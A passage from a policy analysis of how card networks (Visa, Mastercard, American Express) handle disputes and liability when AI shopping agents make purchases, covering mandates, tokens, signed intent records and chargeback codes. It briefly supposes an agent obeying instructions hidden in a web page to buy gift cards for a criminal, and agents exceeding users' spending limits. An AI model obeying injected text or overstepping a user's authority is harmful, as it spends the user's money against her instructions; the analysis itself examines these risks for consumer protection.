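6. Once the agent has found a pair, it asks Visa for payment details under that instruction. Visa checks the agent's signature before it releases them.

The first four steps happen once per card. If the passkey setup fails, the provider normally can't create a purchase instruction, though Visa can approve particular uses without a passkey. If a user later denied giving an instruction that was created without a passkey, the evidence against her would be weaker.

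The instruction record can hold up to 512,000 bytes, ample room for both the user's original request and the provider's summary of it. The original request is often the best evidence that an agent misunderstood, but Visa's published enrolment steps don't require the provider to include it. AP2's mandates also leave it out.

Visa's *Security and Trust* gives "Buy these shoes, but don't spend over 100 USD" as a sample instruction and claims that the network checks each agent purchase in real time. The network can easily enforce the price limit, because every card payment includes an amount. But it would need more data from the agent or the shop to detect that the agent bought the wrong shoes, because an ordinary card payment identifies the shop but not the item.

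### How a shop recognises an approved agent

Many shops block automated visitors because a program that fills baskets at high speed may belong to a fraudster or a ticket tout. Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025 with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for many sites. The protocol lets a shop admit approved agents and block the rest. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes it as a cryptographic standard for telling legitimate agents from "nefarious bots".

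FBT Gibbons breaks the exchange between agent and shop into three parts. The Agent Recognition Signature shows that the network has approved the agent. The Consumer Identity object links the agent to an existing customer profile, so the shop can recognise a returning customer. The Payment Container Signature is a hash of the payment credentials that would reveal any change to them in transit.

All three are useful against fraud, but they mostly concern identity. A shop can know which agent is making a purchase and which customer it represents without knowing what the customer asked for. Of the records in Visa's system, only the passkey approval bears directly on the user's instruction.

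| Record | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Recognition Signature | Visa has approved this agent | Whether the user wanted this purchase |
| Consumer Identity object | The customer for whom the agent claims to act | Whether she wanted this purchase |
| Payment Container Signature | Nobody has altered the payment details | Whether she wanted this purchase |
| Agentic token | Someone enrolled this card with this agent provider | What the agent may buy |
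| Passkey approval of the purchase instruction | Someone who could unlock the user's device agreed to the recorded terms | Whether those terms match what she meant |

The protocol also carries a statement of the agent's intent. A shop can show this statement in a dispute, but it comes from the agent, which may have misunderstood the buyer.

FBT Gibbons goes further, writing that the protocol rejects a payment beyond the user's limits before authorisation and leaves evidence that nobody can credibly deny. The three parts alone probably can't do this, because none appears to contain the limit. Visa presumably compares the payment with the limit inside Visa Intelligent Commerce, where it receives the purchase instruction. If so, a shop that has only the protocol's signatures can't check the limit itself, and can't easily prove later that the agent respected it.

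### What the rulebook has required since April 2026

Visa acknowledges that the public edition of its rules leaves out proprietary material and some security details. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) summarises section 4.1.23, "Agentic Platform Requirements", of the edition of 24 October 2026. The section was numbered 4.1.24 in earlier editions.

| Rule | Main content |
|---|---|
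| 4.1.23.3 | The cardholder must consent and pass an identity check before an agent stores her card or acts on her instructions. Each instruction has an expiry date. |
| 4.1.23.4 | The agent may buy only within the criteria that the cardholder set. It must use the token and pass her details to the merchant. |
| 4.1.23.8 | An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the processing date. |
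| 4.1.23.9 | Repeat orders need the cardholder's consent, and continue until she changes or cancels them or they expire. |
| 4.1.23.10 | The cardholder is responsible for any action of the agent provider. |
| 4.1.23.11 | Visa can disqualify an agent provider. |

Of these rules, Rule 4.1.23.4 protects users most. When an agent with a 100-dollar limit pays 120 dollars, it breaks a Visa rule as well as the user's instruction. Visa can remove the provider from the programme, and breaches of network rules can also bring fines, so providers have a reason to build agents that stay within users' limits. AP2 alone has no comparable sanction.

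None of this gets the user her 120 dollars back, though. The section sets no dispute procedure, and disqualifying a provider doesn't compensate its customers. She can still sue the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority she gave it, because compliance with network rules doesn't bar such claims, according to Goodwin. If her card issuer has already refunded her, the issuer might try a compliance case over the broken rule, but it is unclear whether that procedure applies to an agent provider, which doesn't have to be a bank.

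The rules also recognise a new company between the shop and its customer. Lawyers quoted in Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) point out that most regulation still assumes the two deal with each other directly at the point of sale. A shop might display its delivery charges and returns policy correctly, but on a page that only the agent reads.

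### The cardholder's responsibility and the zero-liability promise

Rule 4.1.23.10 may matter most to users. It makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Chargeflow paraphrases the rule in nearly the same way. According to TinyFish, the rules also require the cardholder to acknowledge this responsibility.

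Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its system. A cardholder never signs them, so the rule can probably bind her only through something she has accepted, such as her card terms or the acknowledgment. Many people will presumably tap through the acknowledgment as they do other terms.

The rule is in tension with Visa's zero-liability policy, which covers unauthorised payments. If an issuer treats an agent's purchase as the cardholder's own, the payment was authorised and the policy doesn't apply. The issuer could then advertise zero liability and still refuse to refund a purchase that broke the cardholder's written limit. The policy was in the core rules before the agent provisions were added. Visa (2024), an earlier edition, has sections on zero liability, including one in the card-issuing chapter that now contains the agent rules.

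How much the user is responsible for depends on which actions the rule covers. If the agent pays $120 despite a $100 limit, the provider has clearly acted, and the rule's wording seems to include the payment. The user could argue that she accepted responsibility only for an agent that obeys rule 4.1.23.4, and that the two rules only make sense together. This is a fair argument about what she agreed to, but neither Chargeflow nor TinyFish reports an exception for agents that break that rule.

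Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and a registered agent follows them and buys gift cards for him. The provider has again acted, at least literally, but the result is much harder to defend here, because zero liability exists largely to protect cardholders from criminals, and a user has very little control over the text her agent reads.

A thief might also enrol a stolen card with his own agent. The cardholder would never have dealt with the provider or acknowledged anything, so she would surely keep her protection. The issuer's identity check at enrolment should stop most of these thieves.

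Statutory rights limit the rule's effect, but how much depends on the type of card and the country. The rule may change little for American debit card users, because Regulation E already makes them liable for most of an agent's overspending if they gave it the card. American credit card users have more to lose, because their issuer must prove that the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a recorded acknowledgment would help prove it. The acknowledgment shouldn't be enough by itself, since accepting responsibility for an agent is different from permitting a particular purchase. A European issuer might argue that the acknowledgment is the form of consent the user agreed on, and the user could point to the spending limit recorded in the same system.

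Chargeflow expects the issuer to carry the fraud risk on authenticated and tokenised payments. An issuer that accepts the user's claim of fraud would therefore lose the 120 dollars, unless it can use rule 4.1.23.10 to leave the loss with her.

The rule covers only registered providers. If a user pastes her card number into an unregistered agent and nobody authenticates the payment, her issuer can usually charge a fraud claim back to the merchant, so it has less reason to resist refunding her. A user who chose Visa's own programme could therefore find a refund harder to get. The programme still protects its users much better against theft and overspending in the first place, and the law may defeat the claim of the user who pasted in her card number. But making refunds harder for programme users would be an odd incentive in a scheme that depends on people using tokens.

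According to Chargeflow, Visa does not specify how an issuer should weigh the rule in a given case. An issuer can always choose to give a refund, and it may well refund 120 dollars to keep a good customer.

### Filing a dispute over an agent's purchase

The issuer chooses the dispute condition for an agent's purchase, as it does for any other. Three conditions cover most problems with a purchase of goods such as shoes: 10.4 for card-absent fraud, 13.1 for goods that never arrive, and 13.3 for goods that are defective or don't match their description. For a fraud claim, Visa's usual 120-day limit generally runs from the date the payment was processed. For the other two conditions, it can run from the delivery date or the expected delivery date.

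Non-receipt disputes cause little difficulty. If an agent orders shoes and the shop doesn't send them, it makes no difference whether the agent or the cardholder placed the order. The same applies if a fake shop fooled the agent, although the shop's acquirer may bear the loss if the shop has vanished.

A complaint that an agent exceeded the user's limit is much harder to file. Suppose a user truthfully tells her issuer that she gave the agent a 100-dollar limit and it paid 120 dollars for shoes that match the shop's description. Condition 10.4 fits badly because she enrolled the card and started the agent, and Condition 13.3 does too because the shoes are as described. Suresh classifies such complaints as dispute claims, not fraud claims.

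Her complaint fits 10.4 easily if she says only that she doesn't recognise the charge, but the issuer may well try 13.3 if she says the shoes were "not what I ordered". A full and honest account of the agent's mistake may therefore be the least likely to succeed. Most users probably won't lie, but many will describe the problem briefly, so the issuer's choice of condition may depend on a few words.

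A user whose agent stayed within its limits has an even weaker case. Goodwin's traveller had one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags, but she received the flight the airline described at the price she had agreed to. She could perhaps argue that the airline never properly disclosed the fare conditions to her. Goodwin advises merchants to make sure the user sees such terms before the agent completes the order.

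Visa has not created a dispute condition for agents, as far as public sources show. TinyFish found none in Visa's or Mastercard's current guides, and Chargeflow's survey, updated on 17 November 2026, describes agent disputes as falling under the ordinary conditions. TinyFish also found that the guides have no field for a mandate's content and no evidence category for how an agent interpreted its instructions. An issuer can presumably still attach such material, but dispute staff have no published standard for judging it.

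### The evidence that merchants and users can produce

A merchant contesting a fraud claim tries to show that the cardholder took part in the purchase, normally by pointing to her device, her internet address and the pages she viewed before she paid. An agent leaves few of these traces, and any it does leave may come from the agent provider's servers.

Agent purchases could weaken one of Visa's main tools against false fraud claims. Compelling Evidence 3.0 lets a merchant compare a disputed payment with the cardholder's earlier, undisputed ones, using data such as the IP address, device and account. In October 2025 Visa began to qualify American payments for it automatically through Visa Secure, its online card check. An agent's IP address may change between orders and so fail to match the earlier payments. Thousands of users may also share an address, which would make a match very weak evidence.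 Even a perfect match would only show that the same customer had bought from the merchant before, and her agent could still have exceeded its limit on the disputed purchase.

Chargeflow recommends that merchants keep the agent's identity, the token data and the consent record for fraud claims. For complaints about the goods, it recommends comparing the order with the mandate and the shop's listing, and including proof of delivery. This advice is sensible, but the comparison requires the merchant to have the mandate. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) describes a hypothetical shop that loses a 10.4 dispute over trail shoes even though they arrived on time and were signed for. In that example, the issuer cares about the cardholder's permission, which the agent's signature doesn't prove.

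The order confirmation that Visa requires has a similar weakness, since it shows what the agent bought, but a user who complains that the agent exceeded her limits mainly needs to prove what she told it to buy. TinyFish also stresses that neither the instruction nor the confirmation records why the agent chose one product over another.

The 120-day minimum for keeping confirmations is also short. If Visa processes a payment for shoes on 1 October, the provider could delete the confirmation after 29 January. If the shoes arrive on 21 October, a not-as-described dispute can still be filed until 18 February, 20 days later. If the issuer files a fraud claim on the last permitted day, the merchant may have to answer it just as the provider becomes free to delete the confirmation. Users who let agents shop for them would benefit from saving the confirmation, and the conversation that led to it,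 on the day of the purchase.

Visa's newer dispute tools mostly help merchants. Visa is testing a service that uses generative AI to draft their responses to chargebacks and predicts which ones they will win. Another service, Order Insight, provides details of a charge to clear up confusion over legitimate purchases. That could also help a user who has forgotten that her agent was going to buy something. Neither service lets a user submit an instruction that her agent ignored.

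### Dispute ratios and the pressure on merchants

When a merchant receives a chargeback, it loses the sale and Visa counts the dispute toward the merchant's ratio in the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. The ratio is the merchant's fraud reports plus disputes, divided by its settled Visa sales made online or otherwise without the card present. Since April 2026, the standard trigger in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region has been a ratio of 1.5%, provided that the merchant also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes combined in a month. Exclusions and regional rules also affect the official ratio.

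Chargeflow offers an invented example of how agents could affect the ratio. Applied to a shop with 100,000 monthly sales, it works like this:

- With no agent orders and a dispute rate of 0.6%, the shop has 600 disputes, far below the trigger.
- If agents place 20,000 of the orders and users dispute 6% of those, the agent orders produce 1,200 disputes.
- The other 80,000 orders produce 480, for a total of 1,680, or 1.68%.

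On this simplified count, the shop is now above both thresholds. The 6% is an assumption, and Chargeflow knows of no public source for the real dispute rate on agent orders. If most users are content with what their agents buy, the problem may never arise.

Visa's rules make acquirers responsible for overseeing their merchants, and Visa publishes risk standards to help them. Goodwin warns that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or the loss of their card processing. Avoiding one more dispute can therefore be worth more than 120 dollars to a shop near the threshold, so the shop may refund an unhappy user at once, even if it did nothing wrong. This pressure helps users even when no dispute condition fits their case. But a shop can also protect itself by refusing orders from agents.

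The ratio measures the wrong company when the agent is at fault. If an agent's mistakes lead 2,000 users to dispute purchases spread evenly across 500 shops, each shop has only four extra disputes, and no shop's ratio would reveal the pattern. Visa could in principle count disputes by agent, since each token belongs to a particular provider, and use rule 4.1.23.11 to disqualify the worst ones. Chargeflow's summary of the rules mentions no such count. Large merchants may be able to make agent providers cover these losses by contract, but smaller ones usually lack the bargaining power.

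### The European purchases and OpenAI's controls

Visa prepared for live purchases through Agentic Ready, a programme in which banks test agent payments. It launched the programme in Europe in March, focusing first on issuers (Visa, 2026), and expanded it globally in late April. Visa says the tests cover enrolment, authentication and authorisation, using live cards and real merchants.

Visa (2026) announced at a conference in Paris on 2 July 2026 that agents had completed purchases on independent European merchants' websites. The agents browsed, chose products and started the payments within limits the cardholders had set. TinyFish counts more than 30 issuers, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, but only four merchants: the travel site lastminute.com, the retailer Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. Lastminute.com's chief executive said it was "early days". The purchases used Visa's passkeys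 to meet Europe's requirement for strong customer authentication.

The announcement shows that an agent can complete a European checkout, but it gives little information about what happens when a purchase goes wrong. Mistakes would be particularly hard to undo in travel. A customer whose agent buys the wrong trainers from Frasers can usually return them within 14 days, but there is usually no right to withdraw from a flight booked by mistake on lastminute.com. The traveller therefore depends much more on Visa's dispute conditions, which don't cover a flight that matches its description and leaves on time.

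On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which Chargeflow calls the EU's first proposal written for AI shopping agents. It would let consumers choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet limits such as a maximum price, or none. Providers would have to disclose conflicts of interest with a merchant and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal doesn't assign chargeback liability, and Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text.

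Visa's collaboration with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, includes similar choices. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* lists spending limits, permitted merchant categories, required approvals, tokenised cards and real-time fraud monitoring. Citing a June report by the Associated Press, it adds that people would watch the purchases closely at first. Some of these features reached the public on 13 November 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The wallet was at first available only to American subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, who approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID.

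These controls reduce the damage an agent can do. A 130-dollar limit stops a 1,300-dollar mistake, and a restriction to sports shops stops the agent from buying a television. Neither stops it from choosing road shoes instead of trail shoes. Required approval gives the user a chance to notice that mistake, which is probably her best protection now. But if she misses it, she has approved the purchase herself, and her dispute becomes harder to win.

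## Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Visa has written duties for agent providers into its public rules. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in the same month of 2025 as Visa's programme, but has concentrated on the technology: registered agents, tokens that work for only one agent, and a format for recording what the user authorised. By the spring of 2026, Mastercard had not updated its public rules on payments and disputes to reflect this technology. A Mastercard user could therefore have good evidence of her instructions without knowing how much it would count in a dispute.

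### From registration to approval

The documentation of the Legal Context Protocol, an outside project, lists the main parts of Agent Pay. For a user who wants running shoes for no more than 130 dollars, they imply roughly these steps:

1. The agent provider registers with Mastercard, in a process called Know Your Agent, and receives credentials that identify its agent.
2. The user adds her card. Mastercard issues an agentic token, which works only for that agent.
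3. She sets her limits and consents to them.
4. The agent finds a pair and visits the shop's website. It signs its web requests under a standard called Web Bot Auth, so the shop's traffic filter can recognise it.
5. At checkout the agent enters the token and a changing security code, the Dynamic Token Verification Code, in the ordinary card fields.
6. The shop's acquirer sends the request to Mastercard, which matches the token to the card and asks the issuer to approve the payment.

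The token links the card to one agent, and the user's recorded limits define what she consented to and serve as evidence that she did. The signature in the fourth step only identifies the agent. Visa's framework also relies on Web Bot Auth, according to AlgeriaTech, so the two networks differ more in what their rules require of agents than in how they recognise them.

Because the agent uses the ordinary card fields, a shop can take these payments without new code. Suresh adds that Mastercard's Acceptance Framework lets shops accept them under their existing card agreements. But a shop that changes nothing probably can't receive a signed record of the user's instructions, so if the user disputes the payment, the shop has little evidence beyond its usual order data.

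Citi and US Bank were the first issuers in Agent Pay. In September 2025, Mastercard (2025) promised that all its US cardholders would be able to try agent purchases before the holiday season, with other countries to follow. Mastercard (2026) announced New Zealand's first authenticated agent transactions, made through the bank Westpac in February 2026, shortly after similar ones in Australia.

### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

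Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it on 5 March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote that Mastercard would build the format into Agent Pay "in the coming months", so purchases before then had to rely on some other record of consent.

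The specification is open source and works with Google's AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, divides the record into three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | Main contents | How long it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The credential provider, for instance the user's bank | Her email address, the last four digits of her card, the card scheme and her device's public key | About a year |
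| 2. Instructions | The user, with her device's private key | If she is present, the final order and payment. If she is absent, her limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes if she is present, 24 hours to 30 days if she is absent |
| 3. Outcome | The agent, with its own private key | The final payment, for the network, and the final order, for the merchant, as two separate records | About 5 minutes |

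Each of the first two layers contains the public key needed to check the signature on the next. Layer 1 contains the public key for the user's device, so only that device can sign Layer 2. Layer 2 contains the agent's public key, so only the agent can sign Layer 3. As with AP2's open mandates, someone who copies the user's limits can't use them without the agent's private key.

The third layer exists only when the agent buys alone. If the user is present, she signs the final order herself and the agent just forwards it. The draft's example is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". If she signs the wrong order, she has made an approved error, and the record would be strong evidence that she approved the order.

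The "outcome" in Layer 3 covers what the agent ordered and paid, but not whether anything arrived, so a shop still needs proof of delivery.

The short lifetimes limit the damage if someone steals a record, but they also mean that an agent watching a price for 45 days needs the user's approval at least twice. The second and third layers have usually expired by the time a dispute starts, and the first may have too if a European user complains after 13 months. An adjudicator can still check old signatures, because expiry only prevents new purchases. But someone must have kept all three layers and the credential provider's public key, and the draft leaves key management to others.

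### A racket and some balls for under 300 dollars

The draft's example of an instruction for a purchase made in the user's absence is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check both the spending limit and the merchant restriction.

Suppose the user signs this on Monday and makes it valid for 14 days. On Thursday the agent adds a $249 racket and two $6 cans of balls to its basket, for a total of $261. It signs a payment record for Mastercard and an order record for the shop. The transaction number in the payment record is the hash of the order, so if someone swapped the racket for a watch, the two would no longer match.

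The limits would stop some other purchases:

- If the racket costs 295 dollars, the total is 307 dollars and the payment fails the amount check.
- If another shop sells the same racket for 200 dollars, the agent can't buy it there, because the user named only Tennis Warehouse.
- If the goods cost 296 dollars and delivery costs 8, the payment presumably fails as well, even if she was thinking only of the price of the goods.

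The agent could, however, buy a child's racket for an adult for 60 dollars. This error within limits would pass every check because the price is below the limit and the shop is the right one.

She could have asked for an adult racket with grip size 3 and been sold one with grip size 2. The draft has fields for a product's name, brand, colour and size, but treats them as "informational context", while software enforces limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. A wrong size might therefore get through at checkout. The mistake should be easier to prove in a dispute, because a person can compare the signed instructions with the order and see that the grip sizes differ.

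The user can also limit the agent to listed items, set a budget or allow repeat orders. A draft on the site of the IETF, the internet standards body, argues that such limits don't go far enough, because they don't tie a purchase to conditions at the time. For example, an agent could follow the user's instructions on price, seller and item but still buy tickets for a tennis match that the organisers had postponed that morning.

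### What the merchant, the network and the issuer see

Verifiable Intent protects privacy through selective disclosure. The signer turns each piece of information into a hash, adding a random number so that nobody can guess the original, and signs the list of hashes. Each recipient gets only the pieces it needs, hashes them, and checks that the results are on the signed list. It cannot read the other pieces.

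In the racket example, Tennis Warehouse receives the final order, and Mastercard receives the final payment and the means of payment. Each presumably also sees the part of the user's instructions that it has to check. Tennis Warehouse would learn that it is an approved merchant, but not that the user would have paid up to 300 dollars. Mastercard would learn the 300-dollar limit, but not necessarily which racket she bought.

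According to the FIDO Alliance, no single participant sees the full record. The agent must be an exception in practice, because it builds both the order and the payment record and needs the user's limits to do so. The agent's provider could therefore hold the most complete record.

Fourez expects merchants to use the record to decide whether a purchase needs further confirmation. A merchant that sees only its own part of the record can spot a vague product description but not an excessive price, so the network or another company that handles the payment has to check the price.

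The issuer's position is less clear, although the user will complain to it first. Under the draft, the two halves of Layer 3 go to the network and the merchant, and the issuer gets no separate record. The FIDO Alliance describes the issuer as receiving some data to look for fraud, and treats a dispute system as another recipient. Mastercard probably has what the issuer needs for a complaint about the price, but if the agent bought the wrong item, such as a child's racket, the issuer has to get the order record from the shop or the agent provider. The shared hash makes it easy to match the two halves, but the draft puts dispute resolution "out of scope", including any duty to hand over a record.

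### What Mastercard's public rules contain

Mastercard divides its public rules among several manuals. Its *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) cover how payments reach the network and how issuers authorise them. In April 2026, FBT Gibbons found that the public version did not address agents. A separate guide covers chargebacks, and TinyFish found no reason code for agents in the guide's May 2026 edition.

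Mastercard's general rulebook doesn't seem to fill the gap. The 2 June 2026 edition (Mastercard, 2026) has chapters on card issuing, service providers and digital wallets, but none of their headings mentions AI agents. Some headings cover features that agents depend on, such as tokens for commerce platforms and cardholder authentication in online token payments. Those rules probably apply to agentic tokens as they do to other tokens.

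One revision in the same edition concerns the identifier that links a merchant-initiated payment to an earlier cardholder-initiated one. Mastercard was thus still refining these two categories, neither of which fits an unattended agent purchase.

FBT Gibbons concludes that Visa has an express rule for these disputes, while the answer for Mastercard has to be inferred from older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes. This difference could benefit Mastercard cardholders. Visa makes cardholders responsible for their agents' actions, but Mastercard's public rules appear to contain no similar clause, so an issuer that wants the cardholder to bear the loss has to rely on the card terms and applicable law.

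But Mastercard's public rules also don't appear to include a duty, like Visa's, to buy only within the user's criteria. Mastercard may impose one in its private contracts with registered agent providers, but the user can't read those contracts and would struggle to use them in an argument with her bank.

### Filing a dispute under the ordinary codes

Mastercard has no chargeback code for agent purchases, so the issuer has to use one written for human buyers. Code 4837 covers payments that the cardholder did not authorise, and the issuer normally has 120 days to file. Code 4853 covers cardholder disputes. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) lists grounds for this code that include goods that were defective or not as described, goods or services that the merchant did not provide, and some failed travel bookings.

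ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026), a guide to dispute software for banks, describes a stage called collaboration between the filing of a dispute and a formal chargeback. Mastercard alerts the merchant, which can offer a refund or a voucher, or send evidence under First-Party Trust, a programme against false claims by cardholders. If the merchant doesn't respond, the formal procedure begins. A merchant that sees an agent's mistake as a customer service problem can settle at this stage, before anyone has to decide what the user authorised.

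Suppose the 307-dollar payment went through despite the 300-dollar limit. The user can truthfully tell her issuer that she did not authorise that amount, which points to code 4837. The shop can answer that she enrolled the card, that the token was valid and that it never saw a limit. Even if both are right, Mastercard's rules don't settle whether a payment by an enrolled agent beyond its limit counts as unauthorised.

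As with Visa, if an issuer accepts the user's claim but can't charge the payment back, it bears the loss. The issuer therefore has a reason to conclude that the user authorised the purchase.

A dispute over the child's racket fits neither code well, for the same reasons as under Visa's conditions. The user did let the agent buy a racket from that shop, and the shop delivered what it described. Suresh thinks merchants can often win these cases, but they have to pay to fight each one.

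A Verifiable Intent record could affect all of these complaints. In its advice on code 4837, Elavon stresses that merchants must provide evidence that the claim is invalid and that verbal agreements don't count. For a purchase at a till, it recommends a print-out showing that the customer used her PIN. A signed record could serve the same purpose for an agent's purchase. But it also contains the user's limits, so it would support her if the agent broke them.

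For now the record seems to be optional evidence. A bank or merchant can presumably attach it to a case, but public rules don't require an issuer to ask for it, a merchant to keep it or dispute staff to give it any particular weight. Banks need such a rule before they can rely on the record against each other, so Fourez's statement that all parties can rely on the audit trail to resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly" is still an aim for the technology, though a reasonable one.

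The record may also affect a dispute most when it is missing. Suresh calls a dispute without a signed mandate "a coin flip", and adds that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A user, honest or not, might therefore do fairly well against a merchant that has no record. Merchants have good reason to want these records, and so do users if they can get the parts that show the agent's mistake.

Merchants also can't reuse their Visa procedures unchanged for Mastercard disputes. The chargeback firm ChargebackStop says Mastercard has more generous time limits and separate rules for monitoring merchants that attract too many disputes. The same mistake by the same agent at the same shop could therefore lead to a different procedure depending on which card the user enrolled.

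### Zero liability for agent purchases

Mastercard does not appear to have said publicly whether its zero-liability policy covers purchases made by AI agents. Fourez promises consumers "clear proof of authorization, accountability, and recourse" once Agent Pay includes Verifiable Intent, but he does not mention zero liability or say who would refund them.

The general rulebook limits a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized use", so the outcome again depends on how that term is defined. A user has a strong claim if a criminal took over the account, but a weak one if the user approved the agent's error. Suresh expects cardholders to keep their chargeback rights in cases of fraud.

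Breaches of a recorded limit fall between these cases. Mastercard could remove the uncertainty at fairly low cost by publicly promising to treat such payments as unauthorised. The amount and the merchant are easy to check, and an agent that respects the limits should produce few claims. The promise would also encourage people to use agentic tokens instead of pasting a card number into a chat. Without it, a cautious user has to ask her own issuer, and two issuers could give different answers about the same purchase.

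### Whether the existing rules are enough

The argument for leaving the rules alone is that most of the payment hasn't changed. In PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce*, Visa vice-president Olaseni Alabede advises acquirers to treat agents as "just another channel", as they once did with online and mobile shopping. An agent starts the purchase, but the tokens and payment systems stay largely the same. His advice is about acquirers' systems, and he works for Visa, the network that did amend its rules. Still, his point applies equally well to Mastercard. Disputes over non-delivery, for example, need no new rule.

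Waiting also has advantages. Agents still make few purchases, and a rule based on guesses about their mistakes could put the loss on the wrong party for years. Suresh thinks the networks could rebuild their liability rules as more data arrives. Users might even prefer no amendment to an early one in which Mastercard copied Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility.

FBT Gibbons expects banks, networks and adjudicators eventually to fit agent purchases into the existing rules, but it can't predict how soon, or who will bear the losses until then. The firm advises financial institutions to set by contract how the issuer, acquirer, merchant and AI company divide a loss, and which logs each must keep. It also recommends audit rights over AI companies, which generally don't have to validate their models as banks do. The user isn't a party to these contracts, so her bank could recover 307 dollars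 from the AI company under one of them and still owe her nothing, unless the law or her card terms require a refund.

Alabede, who doesn't claim that the existing systems are ready, wants acquirers to establish who the agent is, who authorised it, what it may do, how it pays and whether anyone can trace its actions. Without such controls, he warns, "dispute resolution breaks". Verifiable Intent can establish most of these facts, but they don't include whether the user got what she wanted. Alabede puts off the question of how to assign liability until the industry has agreed on the basics.

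The case for an amendment is strongest where a signed record shows that the agent exceeded the user's limits. Suresh argues that AP2 and Verifiable Intent can supply the information, but that only the card networks can close the liability gap at scale. Mastercard is unusually well placed to close it, because it maintains the record format, writes the chargeback rules and decides arbitration cases. It could add a reason code for breaches of the user's limits, require the agent provider to produce the record within a fixed time, and make the provider reimburse whoever paid the refund. The child's racket would still be a hard case, because someone would have to judge what the user meant by "a racket".

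## American Express's promise to cover agent errors

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to protect cardholders from charges that result from a registered shopping agent's mistakes. Visa's and Mastercard's public rules contain no such commitment. The announcement came with the Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE) developer kit, a set of specifications that agent providers can use to register their agents, record users' instructions and obtain payment tokens.

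American Express says it will cover agent errors "in the future", and the protection does not appear to have taken effect by December 2026. The company had completed "thousands" of agent payments in tests by the spring, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. But its system for recording instructions still had no live integrations in October, when ABC Money reported that the full terms were still to come.

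### The conditions so far

For now, the terms are a short list at the foot of a company web page, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*. They leave several basic points open:

| Question | Published condition | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Which cards? | US credit cards that American Express itself issues | Which of these customers are "eligible" |
| Which agents? | Agents that have registered and use the developer kit | The list of registered agents |
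| What is an error? | Errors "include" a purchase that deviates from the instruction the cardholder approved | Whether anything else counts |
| How much does it pay? | The full transaction amount, plus reasonable charges that the error directly caused | Any cap per claim or per year |
| What must the user do first? | Start a return with the merchant, where possible | How to file a claim, and the deadline |
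| What can it refuse? | Fraudulent claims, and some claims where the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify | How it will treat an instruction that is only partly subjective |
| Who decides? | Claims are subject to "review and verification" | Who reviews them, and whether the user can appeal |

The offer therefore excludes debit cards, cards from other countries and cards that other banks issue on the American Express network. American credit card users already have stronger rights than debit card users, so the offer doesn't cover the people with the weakest legal position. It adds to the ordinary dispute process, so a user whose shoes never arrive can still dispute the charge in the usual way.

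### How the instruction reaches the issuer

American Express will pay only if the agent has sent it the user's "authenticated purchase intent", its term for a mandate that the user has approved. Its Intent Intelligence framework creates these records. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes four stages, which for a pair of running shoes would go roughly as follows:

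1. The user asks for green trail shoes for no more than 100 dollars. The agent sends this instruction to American Express, and she proves her identity and approves it.
2. The system creates an identifier for the instruction and a token that represents its main limits.
3. When the agent is ready to buy, it exchanges that token for a payment credential to use at checkout.
4. American Express can compare the purchase with the instruction in later steps, including any dispute.

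According to American Express's *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026), the kit should check that the instruction is still valid and that its limits are satisfied before issuing the credential. etailment's *American Express* (2026) gives an example of a more elaborate limit, under which an agent may buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

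Unlike in AP2 and Verifiable Intent, the issuer receives the instruction before the purchase, so it wouldn't have to ask anyone else for the record after a complaint.

American Express may not know what the agent bought. Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at the company, gives the example of a user who asks for white Nike trainers in size 9 and an agent that mistakenly sends the order to Adidas. The system would block that payment, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). A payment to the wrong shop is easy to spot, but American Express couldn't tell black Nike trainers from white ones unless someone supplied the contents of the basket. The developer kit includes a service for this called Cart Context, but merchants don't have to use it, and its specification was still unfinished in the spring.

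The user also depends on her agent to record her instruction correctly. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, told This Week in Fintech that the company would judge errors by the words the user typed or spoke. But he expects the agent to summarise those words, show her the summary and then send it on. As with AP2's mandates, a mistake in the summary would count against her, because the published terms compare the purchase with the instruction she approved. If she asks for trail shoes and the summary says only "running shoes", her claim for the wrong kind of running shoes would probably fail.

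### One error inside the promise and one outside it

Suppose a user approves the instruction "green trail shoes, size 42, up to 100 dollars", and the agent, acting alone, pays 120 dollars for a pair. The promise covers this breach of her limit. She first asks the shop for a return. When the shop refuses, she claims from American Express, which should credit the full 120 dollars, not just the 20 above her limit. The published terms don't specify whether she may keep the shoes.

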